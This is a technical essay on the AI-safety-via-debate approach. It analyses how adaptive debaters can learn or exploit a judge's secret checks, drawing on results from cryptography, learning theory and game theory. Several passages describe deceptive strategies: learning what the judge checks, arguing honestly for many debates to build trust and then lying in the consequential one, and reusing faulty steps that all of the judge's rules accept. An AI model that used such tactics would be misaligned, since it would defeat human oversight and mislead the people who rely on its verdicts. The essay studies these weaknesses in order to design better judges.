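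Quach and colleagues extend the method to every problem in NP. They begin with an idealised proof system in which the prover receives a long string of random bits that it cannot change, and reveals some of them to the verifier. To produce such bits without a trusted helper, the prover chooses a number r and publishes gʳ. The common string also contains elements h₁, h₂, …, and the prover derives its i-th bit from hᵢʳ. When the prover reveals a bit, it uses the Cramer–Shoup check to show that the bit came from the same r. The security of the hidden bits rests on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody can efficiently compute gᵃᵇ from g, gᵃ and gᵇ. Every previously known reusable scheme for all of NP needed an assumption that was already strong enough to build proofs anyone can check.

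When both players play optimally, the verdict is also predictable, since it depends almost entirely on whether the claim is true. But a prover who misreports head 1 while defending a true claim makes the verdict depend on the judge's secret, just as a spoiled proof does. The prover may lose the debate, but it learns from the verdict whether the judge is tracking head 1.

The judge who compares fingerprints of two passes through a formula would have a similar problem if it reused its random number r. In the earlier example, with r = 2, the announcements 3, 5 and 8 have the fingerprint 5 × 7 × 10, which is 47 modulo 101. A debater who has discovered r can replace the 5 and the 8 with 3 and 12 without changing the fingerprint, whatever prime the judge uses, because 5 × 14 equals 7 × 10. In a real debate, the replacements would also have to be permissible announcements, but a debater who knows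 r in advance can search for ones that are.

### The rejection problem

A scheme can depend on reusing a secret. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) considers a client with a weak computer who pays a worker to compute the same function for many different inputs. The client does a one-time setup that takes time proportional to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function. It can then check each result in time proportional to the result's length. For a circuit of a billion gates with a 100-bit output, each check takes almost no work, but the setup takes about as much work as running the computation once. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) also separates a very efficient online stage from an offline stage. The client saves work only if it can spread the setup over many inputs.

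In *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*, Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan point out that several such schemes, including the one by Gennaro and colleagues, have a "rejection problem". A dishonest worker who sees which results the client accepts can eventually get the client to accept a wrong one. The client could repeat the setup after each rejection, but a worker who cheats openly every time would then make the client do as much work as if it had never hired anyone. The client could also keep its verdicts secret, though a worker will probably notice a rejection when the client refuses to pay.

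Parno and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the long-term secret from the check. Suppose the function F answers yes or no. The client encrypts two random messages, both labelled with the input x. The worker's key opens the first only if F(x) is yes, and the second only if F(x) is no. The worker proves its answer by returning the message it can open. The client picks new messages for every input, so a verdict on one input does not help the worker cheat on another.

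This design is less general and requires a more powerful form of encryption. It works only for functions that attribute-based encryption can handle, and the efficient schemes available at the time supported only Boolean formulas. Encrypting the messages must also take less time than computing F, or the client saves no time.

Debate has a problem similar to the rejection problem when the judge's secret is hard to replace. A random head takes only two coin tosses to replace, but a private set of test cases that experts spent a year preparing is more like the client's setup. A debater who doesn't mind losing can use it up.

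### A judge whom the prover can reset

So far the prover has learned only from verdicts. A judge who sends messages can reveal more, especially if the prover can reset the judge to an earlier point and try something else. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) study such provers in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*. They have in mind verifiers such as smart cards, which may lose their memory when someone cuts the power and then reuse the same random bits. A proof system is resettably sound if the verifier almost never accepts a false statement, even when the prover can reset it.

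Such a verifier is much weaker against a prover with unlimited computing power. Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof if the verifier can toss new coins. But Barak and colleagues show that resettably sound proofs exist only for problems in NP/poly, which is NP plus a fixed advice string for each input length.

Their argument also counts what the prover can rule out. A verifier with ℓ random bits has 2^ℓ possible settings. The prover runs sessions that are sure to eliminate at least 1 per cent of the remaining settings for as long as it can find them. Since 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half, every 69 such sessions cut the remaining settings at least roughly in half, so there can be at most about 69ℓ of them, or 69,000 for a verifier with 1,000 bits. After that, the prover always has a strong chance of predicting the verifier's behaviour in the next session. A predictable verifier gains little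 from asking questions, because the prover could write down the whole conversation in advance, which is the kind of proof NP allows.

Barak and colleagues also give a fix that works against provers with limited computing power. It applies to protocols with a constant number of rounds in which the verifier's messages are random strings. The verifier computes each message by applying a secret pseudorandom function to the entire conversation so far, instead of tossing coins. If a prover resets the verifier, it gets the same reply when it repeats itself and a reply it could not have predicted when it says something different.

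The resulting bound is weaker. If the original protocol has c rounds and the resetting prover sends at most m messages in total, its chance of success can be up to mᶜ times that of an ordinary prover. With 1,000 messages and three rounds, the factor is a billion. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ in the original protocol then gives a bound of about 1 in 1,100, while 2⁻⁸⁰ gives less than 1 in 10¹⁵. The designer therefore has to start with a much smaller error. Soundness also now depends on the prover being unable to break the pseudorandom function.

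A debate judge could choose what to check in the same way, by applying a secret function to the claim and the transcript. It would have to choose after the debaters had committed to their statements. Gezer's judge could not use this method, because it requires more than constant memory. The same transcript would also always lead to the same check, so a prover who got away with a lie once could repeat the debate and get away with it again. Adding a serial number for each debate to the function's input prevents this, if the judge can keep count.

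A judge who can keep count does not need protection against every kind of reset. Barak and colleagues cite work by Micali and Reyzin on verifiers with a long-term public key, which distinguishes four kinds of soundness: for one proof, for proofs in sequence, for simultaneous proofs, and under resets. A protocol may have one of these without having a stronger one. A judge who finishes each debate before starting another needs only soundness for proofs in sequence, but an AI judge with many copies running at once also needs soundness for simultaneous proofs.

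### The reusable holdout

Statisticians face the same kind of leak when they reuse a holdout set, which is data they keep out of training to test a model. An analyst who gets an exact score after every test can learn every hidden label by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. Even an honest analyst who keeps the changes that improve the score will gradually fit the model to the holdout set, and the score will stop being a fair test.

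Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their algorithm compares the model's scores on the training data and the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training score, which was already available. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

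The algorithm thus counts only surprising answers toward its limit, like the second way of counting above. The holdout set has to grow with the logarithm of the total number of tests and roughly with the square root of the number of surprising answers. In exchange, the analyst gets less precise scores and has to collect new data once the limit is reached.

An organisation that tests debaters on a private list of questions with known answers could use this method. It suits average scores better than individual verdicts, because a little noise does no harm to an average but makes some verdicts wrong.

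### Long private schedules

A judge may not be able to toss coins in the middle of a debate, and people are poor at making up random choices. The judge can instead draw a long random schedule once, keep it private, and follow it. If no part of the schedule is ever reused, it works as well as tossing new coins. For 100 debates with 17 rounds and two coin tosses per round, 3,400 bits (425 bytes) are enough. Problems arise when the schedule is too short for the whole series of debates and the judge has to start it again from the beginning.

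Game theorists have studied this situation using repeated games between automata. In the simplest version, the prover lies about one of two heads in each round and the judge checks one. The judge wins if they choose the same head. This is the game of odds and evens, and in a single round, each side can guarantee a win half the time by choosing at random. In the repeated game, each player is an automaton whose current state determines its move, and the opponent's move helps determine the next state. A player may choose its automaton at random before the first round but cannot randomize afterwards, so the judge's secret is its choice of automaton.

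Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) is about how much a player gains from having a larger automaton than its opponent in a repeated zero-sum game. As both automata grow, the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, even if the size of one is a polynomial in the size of the other. So if the judge has n states and the prover has n³, the prover's advantage disappears as n grows, and the judge catches the prover about half the time, just as it would by flipping new coins every round.

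The prover needs exponentially more states to keep a lasting advantage. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives a nearly exact figure for this game. A single automaton with 2ⁿ times a polynomial factor states can beat every n-state automaton in all but finitely many rounds, and no automaton with noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ states can.

A prover can need exponentially more states than the judge it is learning. For example, a judge who repeats a random list of n binary choices needs n states, one for each place in the list. A prover who has learned the list has to remember n bits, which takes 2ⁿ possible memory states.

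The prover needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states to memorise a list of 1,000 choices, which takes only 125 bytes of memory. An AI debater with access to past verdicts can therefore easily beat a person who works through a fixed checklist. A computer judge can do better, because each extra bit of memory doubles its number of states. With 40 bits, it has about a trillion states, and a prover that can beat every judge of that size needs about 137 gigabytes. With 128 bits, the prover would need far more memory than any possible computer could have. However, these figures are for a prover that can beat every judge of a given size, and a judge with a simple habit is easy to beat however much memory it has.

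Theoretical results on debate usually put no limit on the debaters. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000) examines games between a player restricted to automata of limited size and an unrestricted opponent. If the judge is an automaton with n states and the game is odds and evens, an unrestricted prover can list all the n-state automata that fit the judge's past choices and predict the move most of them would make next. Each wrong prediction at least halves the list. The list starts with at most (2n²)ⁿ automata, because each state needs one of two moves and two next states. Against a judge with 1,000 states, the prover therefore loses at most about 21,000 rounds and wins the rest.

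### Where the judge is not a player

These theorems are about players who choose their automata to get the best payoff. A debate judge has no payoff of its own, and nobody chose a human judge's habits to be hard to predict. If we assign the judge a loss of 1 for every false claim it accepts, it can avoid any loss by rejecting everything. Adding a loss for every true claim it rejects fixes this, but then an honest prover wants the same verdict as the judge, while a dishonest one wants the opposite. The game between the judge and the prover is no longer zero-sum, so Ben-Porath's theorem does not apply directly.

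Outside zero-sum games, a player can benefit from being predictable. Gilboa and Samet argued in 1989 that a player limited to finite automata may do better than an unlimited opponent, because the opponent learns what the automaton does and adapts to it. The limited player is in effect the Stackelberg leader. If everyone knows that a judge rejects any statistical claim without a source, provers who want to win will supply sources. This habit works because knowing what the judge requires doesn't help a prover pass off a false source as a real one. But if provers know that the judge checks only the first source, they can put false sources after a real one.

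The payoff in these repeated games is also a long-run average, so a million wrong verdicts at the start wouldn't change it. A real series of debates is finite, and one debate may matter more than all the rest. Following a good schedule doesn't make any single check more reliable either, so the judge still has to hold many rounds in each debate.

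## A judge who learns from corrected verdicts

Every judge in the previous sections keeps one acceptance rule for the whole series of debates, even if it uses new random bits each time. A judge who finds out afterwards whether its verdict was right can change the rule. The guarantee for such a judge is a mistake bound, which is a limit on the number of wrong verdicts over any allowed sequence of cases.

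In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove such bounds for a learner that checks the step-by-step reasoning of language models. Their model is not a model of debate, because it has no refuter, but most of it also applies to debate.

### Naming the first faulty step

In each round, the learner sees a problem and a chain of L reasoning steps. It names the first faulty step, or answers ∞ if it finds none. An oracle, such as a human expert, then reveals the correct answer. If the learner answers ŷ and the truth is y, there are two ways to be wrong:

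- a soundness mistake, ŷ > y, means that the learner let a faulty step through;
- a completeness mistake, ŷ < y, means that the learner rejected a valid step.

Suppose the first fault in a ten-step chain is at step 6. The answers 8 and ∞ are soundness mistakes, and the answer 3 is a completeness mistake. All three count, although a learner who answers 3 or 8 is right that the chain contains a fault.

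The learner starts with a set H of n candidate rules. Each rule takes a problem and a chain up to some step, and classifies the last step as valid or invalid, assuming that the earlier steps are valid. The main assumption is that one rule in H always agrees with the oracle, though the learner doesn't know which one. The problems and chains can come from anywhere, even from an opponent who chooses them after seeing all the learner's earlier answers.

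Balcan and colleagues show that the learner can judge a chain one step at a time. Given a learner that judges only the last step of a chain whose earlier steps are valid, they build one that judges whole chains and makes no more false acceptances and no more wrong rejections than the first. The converse also holds if there is some step that every rule in H rejects. From here on, the learner therefore accepts or rejects a single step.

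### Majority voting and a learner that must be sure

The simplest learner keeps a list of the rules that have agreed with every correction so far, and it accepts a step if most of them accept it. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the listed rules were wrong too, and it deletes them. If it starts with n rules, at most n/2^M remain after M mistakes. The right rule is always among them, so M can be at most log₂ n. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

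Voting treats the two kinds of mistake alike. A learner that must never accept a faulty step has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule classifies it as faulty. If the rejection is wrong, the learner may be able to delete only that one rule, so it can make up to n − 1 mistakes.

One class of rules reaches this figure. Under each rule, exactly one of n possible steps is faulty, and the faulty step is different for each rule. A learner that must never accept a faulty step rejects every step it hasn't yet seen confirmed, so an opponent can make it reject n − 1 valid steps. A learner allowed one false acceptance can accept every step until the oracle corrects it. That correction identifies the faulty step, so the learner makes only one mistake.

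### The mistake tree

To find the best trade-off for any class of rules, Balcan and colleagues describe the opponent's strategy as a tree. Each internal node is a step for the learner to judge, together with its problem and the steps before it, and has two outgoing edges labelled "faulty" and "valid". The opponent starts at the root and always contradicts the learner, so each edge it follows is one mistake. If the learner accepts the step, the opponent follows the "faulty" edge, and the mistake is a false acceptance. If the learner rejects the step, the opponent follows the "valid" edge, and the mistake is a wrong rejection.

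The opponent must stay consistent with some rule in H. A class H "shatters" the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in H gives all the labels on that path.

A tree is (k, m)-difficult if every path with at most k "faulty" edges has a length of at least m. The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension of H with budget k, written SC-Ldim(H, k), is the largest m for which H shatters a (k, m)-difficult tree. If there is no largest m, the dimension is infinite. (The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree that H shatters, and it equals the best deterministic mistake bound when both kinds of mistake count the same.)

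By Theorem 2.6, if SC-Ldim(H, k) = m, some algorithm makes at most k false acceptances and at most m mistakes overall on every sequence that fits a rule in H. This bound is exact, because an opponent can force at least m mistakes on any deterministic algorithm that guarantees at most k false acceptances.

For a single step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. If all the remaining rules agree, give their answer.
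2. If they disagree and no false acceptances are left in the budget, reject.
3. Otherwise, compute two numbers. The first, m_c, is the dimension, with budget k, of the remaining rules that call the step valid. The second, m_s, is the dimension, with budget k − 1, of those that call it faulty.
4. Reject if m_c ≤ m_s, and accept otherwise.
5. After the correction, delete every rule that disagreed with it. If the learner accepted a faulty step, reduce k by one.

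Here m_c is the number of mistakes an opponent could still force after a wrong rejection, and m_s is the number after a false acceptance. The learner chooses the answer that, if wrong, would leave fewer mistakes for an opponent to force. In the class with one faulty step and a budget of one, m_c is 1 and m_s is 0 as long as at least three candidates remain, so the learner accepts.

Computing these dimensions may be very slow. Balcan and colleagues describe their algorithms as primarily information-theoretic and leave the search for efficient versions open.

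### A million candidate rules

For a finite class, counting leaves gives an upper bound. A (k, m)-difficult tree has at least

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1)

leaves, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of m. Each leaf needs a rule of its own, so this sum cannot exceed n. For n = 1,000,000, the bound is:

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes overall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
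| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

For example, with two false acceptances allowed, m = 181 gives a sum of 988,442, while m = 182 gives 1,004,914, which is too large. Balcan and colleagues state the bound of 19 for budgets of 18 or more, but the sum already gives that bound at a budget of 13.

The first permitted false acceptance makes by far the largest difference. These figures are upper limits for any class of a million rules, and a particular class can be much easier to learn. Suppose a puzzle has 20 possible moves, each either allowed or forbidden, which gives 2²⁰ candidate rules, slightly more than a million. A learner that accepts only the moves it has seen confirmed never makes a false acceptance, and each wrong rejection confirms one more move, so it makes at most 20 mistakes, compared with 999,999 in the table. Balcan and colleagues give a river-crossing puzzle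 as an example.

For other classes, the optimal number of mistakes drops sharply at certain limits on false acceptances. Suppose 10 of 30 steps are faulty, along with one of a million other steps. By their formula, the optimal number of mistakes is 1,000,019 if no false acceptances are allowed, 21 if between one and ten are allowed, and 11 if eleven or more are allowed. A designer who wanted few false acceptances would allow one here, because allowing none adds about a million mistakes and allowing ten is no better than allowing one.

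When the class of possible rules is infinite, there may be no limit on the learner's total mistakes if it is allowed too few false acceptances. In one of their examples, the unknown rule is a direction in d-dimensional space, and a step is valid if it lies in the span of that direction and some vectors given in the problem. A learner allowed d − 1 false acceptances can keep its total mistakes to at most d − 1. If it is allowed fewer, an opponent can force any number of mistakes.

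A designer can also weight each kind of mistake by its harm instead of setting a budget. For the class with one faulty step among n candidates, the lowest total harm that a learner can guarantee is the harm from one false acceptance or from n − 1 wrong rejections, whichever is smaller. If a false acceptance does as much harm as 1,000 wrong rejections, the learner should accept unfamiliar steps when there are a million candidates but reject them when there are 500.

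### Putting the learner in the judge's seat

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to model the judge of a debate as an online learner. In the closest one, by Lechner and colleagues, the debaters learn while the judge stays fixed. They found very little earlier work on learning in debate, and the two closest papers they name treat debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. The argument below applies the theorem of Balcan and colleagues to a simple kind of debate and is not a published result.

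The prover writes an argument of at most L steps that ends in the claim. The refuter points to one step, and the judge rules only on that step, accepting the claim if it finds the step valid. We assume that every true claim has an argument without faults and that every argument for a false claim has at least one fault.

The theorem requires the steps before the disputed one to be valid. An honest refuter ensures this by pointing to the first fault. If the prover is honest, every step is valid, so the condition holds wherever a dishonest refuter points. The condition therefore holds whenever at least one debater is honest. If the judge uses the algorithm above and learns the truth about the disputed step after each debate, it gives at most m wrong verdicts over any number of debates and accepts at most k false claims.

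If neither debater is honest, the refuter may point to a second fault and ignore the first. The right rule can give any verdict on a step that follows a fault, so the correction could make the judge delete the right rule from its list. Whoever supplies the correction should therefore say when an earlier step is faulty, and the judge should then leave the list unchanged.

The bound also holds against adaptive debaters. The algorithm is deterministic and has no secret, so the debaters can know its entire state and predict every verdict. Even if they use this to choose the worst possible sequence of debates, the theorem still applies. When a lie succeeds, the judge deletes every rule that accepted it, so the same step cannot succeed again in the same context. With a fixed judge, a prover who has discovered which head the judge tracks can repeat a successful lie forever.

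The prover could make the two-state judge in the first section lenient by losing on purpose, but that tactic doesn't help it evade this bound, because a judge who updates only on correct labels learns something true from a bad move. The prover can choose what the judge learns and when, but it can't make the judge delete the right rule.

### The debate that matters

A judge who makes 19 mistakes in 10,000 debates is wrong less than 0.2 per cent of the time. But the bound doesn't limit when those mistakes happen, so an adaptive prover can choose the timing. It can argue honestly in 9,999 minor debates, using only steps on which all the remaining rules agree. The judge gets every one of them right and learns nothing. In the one debate that matters, the prover uses a faulty step that most of the remaining rules accept. The judge then accepts a false claim, but one mistake in 10,000 debates is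 well within the bound.

If the organisation picks the consequential debate at random after all the debates are over, the debaters cannot save a lie for it, and the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 0.19 per cent. Real decisions seldom fit this arrangement, because their importance is usually obvious beforehand.

With a budget of zero, the judge never accepts a false claim in any debate, but it may reject a true one in the debate that matters. A judge who can tell which debates are important could combine the two approaches. In important debates, it would accept a step only if every remaining rule did, and in the others it would take a vote among the rules. It would never accept a false claim in an important debate, and with a million candidate rules it would make at most 19 mistakes in the rest. It could still make very many wrong rejections in important debates, because the debaters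 can avoid teaching it anything useful in the minor ones.

Balcan and colleagues turn their lifetime bound into a guarantee for each new problem, but they need further assumptions. The training problems come at random from a fixed distribution, and language models propose the steps. The verifier learns online from its mistakes, and a second set of problems then serves to select one version of it, which stays fixed. The combined system answers a new problem either with a full chain of reasoning or with "I don't know". With high probability over the training, the chance that it gives a faulty chain is at most

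ε · M_s / (M_s + M_c),

where M_s and M_c are the bounds on the two kinds of mistake and ε is a target that determines how many training problems are necessary. For M_s = 1, M_c = 20 and ε = 5 per cent, this is about 0.24 per cent.

The models that propose the steps may react to the verifier's answers within one problem but must start each new problem without memory of the last, which rules out a debater who waits for the important case. The important case must also come from the same distribution as the training problems.

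The verifier must make its own mistakes during training. Balcan and colleagues compare it with a learner that studies only records of a perfect verifier. They construct a model that becomes more likely to propose a certain faulty step after a wrong rejection. A perfect verifier never rejects wrongly, so its records almost never show this behaviour. A learner trained on m such records must either reject valid steps at a constant rate or accept faulty reasoning at a rate of at least about d/m, where d measures the complexity of the class of rules. Training on the learner's own interactions reduces the second rate to about 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors. An organisation that trains a judge only on an expert's old cases would likewise have no examples of how debaters respond to the judge's own errors.

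### Learning from a fixed source of cases

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had earlier studied learners that do all their learning from a random sample. In the simplest version, the learner sees random chains of reasoning, each labelled with its first fault, and picks any rule that fits them all. To be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new chains, with confidence 1 − δ, it needs

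(1/ε) · (ln n + ln(1/δ))

examples. With a million rules, an error of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, this is about 1,840.

This guarantee applies only to chains from the same distribution as the sample. A language model told that step 5 is faulty will replace that step and try again, possibly until the verifier accepts something. The verifier's answers thus lead the model to write chains unlike those in the sample. A debater who looks for the judge's weak points does this deliberately.

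A stronger goal is to reject every faulty chain, whatever its source, while the problems still come from a fixed distribution. The amount of data needed depends on what the learner sees. If it sees one random correct chain per problem, it can safely accept only the chains that every remaining rule accepts. With a million rules, the general bound for accepting at least 90 per cent of the correct chains on 99 per cent of problems is about 693 million examples. Some of that may be slack in the proof, but for some classes of a million rules, 250,000 examples aren't enough to accept even half of the correct chains while reliably rejecting the faulty ones. The cause is the same as for the online learner that must be sure, since any of the remaining rules might be the right one.

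If each problem has only a few correct chains and the learner sees all of them, about 1,840 problems are enough again. The learner can then work out where any other chain goes wrong, which is the first step where it departs from all the correct ones. This requires a finite set of possible steps. The resulting verifier makes no errors on at least 99 per cent of problems, no matter how someone constructs the chain. It therefore protects individual cases, which a lifetime bound does not, and it needs no corrections after training. But a prover who can choose the problem may be able to find one in the remaining 1 per cent.

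### Who supplies the corrections

Corrections to whole verdicts are hard to get in debate, but this learner only needs to know whether one step was valid.

The refuter reduces the work of making this correction. Without one, if the judge accepts a chain of 100 steps, an expert who wants to know whether the judge missed something may have to check all 100. With a refuter, the judge rules on one step, and the expert checks only that step. This saves less work if the expert also has to read the earlier steps to understand it.

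The expert doesn't have to check every debate either. A learner can update only after mistakes without worsening its worst-case bound, so the judge could wait for the loser to appeal. An honest debater who loses knows that the verdict is wrong and appeals, and the expert examines the disputed step. With a million rules and majority voting, at most 19 appeals can succeed. Dishonest debaters may also appeal, and there is no limit on how often they fail, so the organisation would need a charge for failed appeals, which honest debaters would never pay as long as the expert is never wrong.

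Solved problems are another source of corrections. Balcan and colleagues point out that a list of all the correct chains for a problem can replace the expert, since a step is valid exactly when it continues one of the listed chains. A judge could train on such problems before it hears debates about open ones. But rules that agree on every solved problem may disagree on the open ones, where there is no list to correct the judge.

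None of this helps with a step that no expert can assess. The prover can break it into smaller steps, but if the smallest ones still depend on a judgement that nobody can check, the judge has no corrected verdicts to learn from.

### Wrong labels and missing rules

The algorithms above permanently delete a rule after a single disagreement, so one wrong label can eliminate the correct rule. In the earlier class with one faulty step, suppose the expert mistakenly calls that step valid. The judge deletes the correct rule, and all the remaining rules accept the faulty step, so even a judge with a budget of zero accepts it the next time. If the expert then labels it correctly, the judge deletes the remaining rules too and has no basis for another verdict.

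Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels and missing rules as open problems. In ordinary online learning, which counts both kinds of mistake alike, Lechner and colleagues cite a bound of

k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where k is now the number of wrong labels and L is the Littlestone dimension. For 100 wrong labels and L = 19, the main term is 100, and the others are a constant times about 63. A judge can thus tolerate occasional noise. However, this bound doesn't limit false acceptances separately, so the promise of a budget is lost.

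The same formula applies if no rule in H is right, but the labels that the best rule gets wrong then count as wrong labels. If the best rule fails on 1 per cent of steps and the cases are random, 10,000 debates contain about 100 such labels. But debaters choose what to argue about, so a prover who finds one kind of faulty step that every rule in H accepts can use it in every debate. Then k grows as fast as the number of debates, and the bound becomes useless. Measuring the judge's regret against the best rule in H doesn't solve this, because that rule fails too.

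A learning judge's mistakes may also mislead debaters who are learning from its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues show that if k verdicts are wrong, cooperative debaters can keep their expected mistakes to at most 16kd, where d is the number they would need to make with a perfect judge. If this bound also covers errors that depend on what the debaters say, debaters with d = 5 could keep their expected mistakes to at most 1,520 when the judge makes 19.

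### Late labels and changing standards

Corrections often arrive late, which can raise the bound on mistakes. If each correction arrives 100 debates late, the judge can run 101 copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy receives its correction before its next debate. A bound of 19 mistakes then becomes 101 × 19 = 1,919. Some of this increase is unavoidable. In the class with one faulty step, the judge would normally make one false acceptance, but with this delay the prover can repeat the lie in 101 debates before the first correction arrives. A judge with a budget of zero still makes no false acceptances, because it accepts only what every remaining rule accepts, but it may reject the same valid step many times while it waits for a correction.

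The right rule may also change, for instance if the organisation revises its standards of evidence. If the judge includes each debate's number in the problem, a rule that changes over time becomes a single longer rule. With n original rules, T debates and at most S changes, there are at most C(T − 1, S) · n^(S+1) longer rules. For a million original rules, 1,000 debates and two changes, that is about 5 × 10²³, and majority voting makes at most 78 mistakes. This is about four times the bound for a fixed rule, which seems tolerable.

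Change is much worse for a judge who must be sure. A step that was valid earlier may be faulty now, so an old confirmation no longer justifies accepting it. As long as another change is possible, such a judge may have to reject almost everything.

### Learning the truth only after acceptance

When the judge learns the truth from consequences instead of from an expert, it may find out about only one kind of mistake. If it accepts the claim that a bridge design is safe, someone builds the bridge, and any fault eventually shows. If it rejects the claim, nobody builds the bridge or finds out whether the design was sound. Learning theorists call this "apple tasting", because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it.

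Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) write in *Apple Tasting* that Helmbold and others first studied the problem in 2000. Raman and colleagues show that when one rule in the class is right, the expected number of mistakes in T rounds either stays constant, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class. With full feedback, only the first and last are possible.

An example shows where √T comes from. Suppose only one of many kinds of claim is true, and the judge doesn't know which. It could accept each unfamiliar kind with probability p. In T debates, it then makes at most about pT false acceptances, and it rejects the true kind about 1/p times before it first accepts it and learns the truth. A lower p means fewer false acceptances but more wrong rejections. For 10,000 debates, the best choice is p = 1/100, which gives about 100, or √T, of each.

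*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that classes learnable with full feedback remain learnable with this weaker feedback, even by a deterministic learner. For randomised learners, it cites a mistake bound proportional to √(LT), where L is again the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of debates. For some classes, deterministic learners must do worse than this bound. With L = 19 and T = 10,000, √(LT) is about 436, compared with at most 19 mistakes under full feedback.

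A judge that must never accept a false claim cannot learn under apple tasting, where it finds out whether a step was valid only if it accepts the step. It accepts a step only when all the remaining rules agree that the step is valid, so the feedback eliminates none of them. When the rules disagree, it rejects the step and gets no feedback. Its list of rules therefore never changes, and it can reject the same true claim in every debate.

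The organisation can avoid this by checking some of the rejected claims. If it audits each rejection with a probability of one in ten, the judge discovers on average one in ten wrong rejections. In the puzzle with 20 moves, a judge who must be sure needs at most 20 such discoveries, so the expected number of wrong rejections is at most 200, however many debates there are. The debaters must not know in advance which rejections the organisation will audit, or they could wait for an unaudited debate to make a true claim that the judge would wrongly reject.

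## A regret-minimising judge facing debaters who plan ahead

A mistake bound is of little use to a judge whose candidate rules may all be wrong. The usual substitute is regret, which is the judge's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by keeping to the single choice that was best in hindsight. A judge is "no-regret" if its average regret per debate shrinks towards zero as the debates go on, whatever the debaters do.

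The simplest thing for such a judge to learn is which debater to believe. In each debate, debaters A and B each state an answer, sometimes the same one. The judge sides with one debater, then learns the correct answer, and loses 1 if that debater was wrong.

### Following the better record

A judge who "follows the leader" sides with whichever debater has made fewer errors so far. This is the best possible rule if the debaters err at random at fixed rates, according to Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. But debaters who know the rule can make the judge wrong every time, by having the one the judge is about to believe lie while the other tells the truth. After 100 debates, the judge has been wrong 100 times and each debater only 50. Every deterministic rule has this weakness because the debaters can predict the judge's next choice, so a no-regret judge has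 to randomise.

Multiplicative weights is the standard way to do that. Each debater starts with a weight of 1. After each debate, the judge multiplies the weight of every debater who was right by 1 + ε, and it believes each debater with a probability proportional to its weight. With ε = 1, a debater who has been right three times more often than its opponent has eight times the weight, so the judge believes it with probability 8/9. For T debates and k options, setting ε = √(ln k / T) keeps the expected regret below

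2√(T ln k).

With two debaters, that is about 20 mistakes in 140 debates and 167 in 10,000.

### Building trust and spending it

The following example is not a published result. Debater A is honest and right for 100 debates, then lies in the next 40.

| Debates | A's errors | B's errors | Errors of a judge who follows the better record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 101–140 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
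| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The judge breaks ties in favour of A. Just before A's last lie, A has made 39 errors and B has made 40, so the judge still believes A. The judge is wrong 40 times in a row. Always believing A would also have led to 40 errors, as would always believing B, so the judge's regret is zero.

Multiplicative weights does little better. At the recommended learning rate for 140 debates, ε = 0.07, the expected number of wrong verdicts is about 9 in the first 100 debates and 31 in the last 40. With ε = 1, it is about 1 in the first 100 and 39 in the last 40. In both cases the expected total is below 41 and the regret is at most half a mistake. The higher rate makes the judge trust A sooner, so A deceives it more often in the last 40 debates.

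B's errors determine how many of A's lies the judge will accept. If B is honest but mistaken in 5 per cent of 1,000 debates, A can tell about 50 lies before it loses the lead, provided it makes no other errors.

If B is always right, A loses most of this opportunity, because 100 honest debates only bring A's record level with B's. A judge who follows the better record then believes at most A's first lie. A judge who uses multiplicative weights gives an expected 1.3 wrong verdicts over all 40 lies with ε = 1, or about 9 with ε = 0.07. But because the records are tied when A first lies, a debater who lies only once, in the debate that matters most, still has an even chance of success against a judge who uses multiplicative weights.

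All of this assumes that the debaters choose their own answers. If the organiser assigns sides by coin toss, each debater has to defend the false answer about half the time. Even the best single debater is then wrong in about half the debates, so having no regret about whom to believe guarantees the judge no better accuracy than guessing. To do better, the judge has to learn about arguments instead of debaters.

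Against a more demanding benchmark that may switch debaters once, the judge's regret is 40, because believing A for 100 debates and then B would have produced no errors. A judge could also count only the last ten debates in which A and B disagreed, and it would then stop believing A after six lies. But ten debates are too few to reliably identify the better debater when both are honest and one is only slightly more accurate.

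### What ordinary regret holds fixed

A deeper problem with the benchmark is that ordinary regret scores every alternative on the debates that actually took place, as if the debaters would have said the same things to a different judge. Believing A throughout scores 40 errors because A told 40 lies, but A told them because the judge believed A. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe this as the opponent reacting to the player's original choices while the player secretly makes others. They propose "policy regret", which scores each alternative as if the whole series were rerun with it.

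Let fₜ give the loss in debate t as a function of all the judge's choices so far, x₁, …, xₜ. The two definitions, with expectations if the judge randomises, are:

- ordinary regret: Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y);
- policy regret: Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

In the example, the rerun may change nothing if the judge can only believe A or believe B. A judge who always believed A would have heard the same lies, and one who always believed B would have suffered B's 40 errors. The rerun makes a difference when the judge has an option that changes how the debaters behave.

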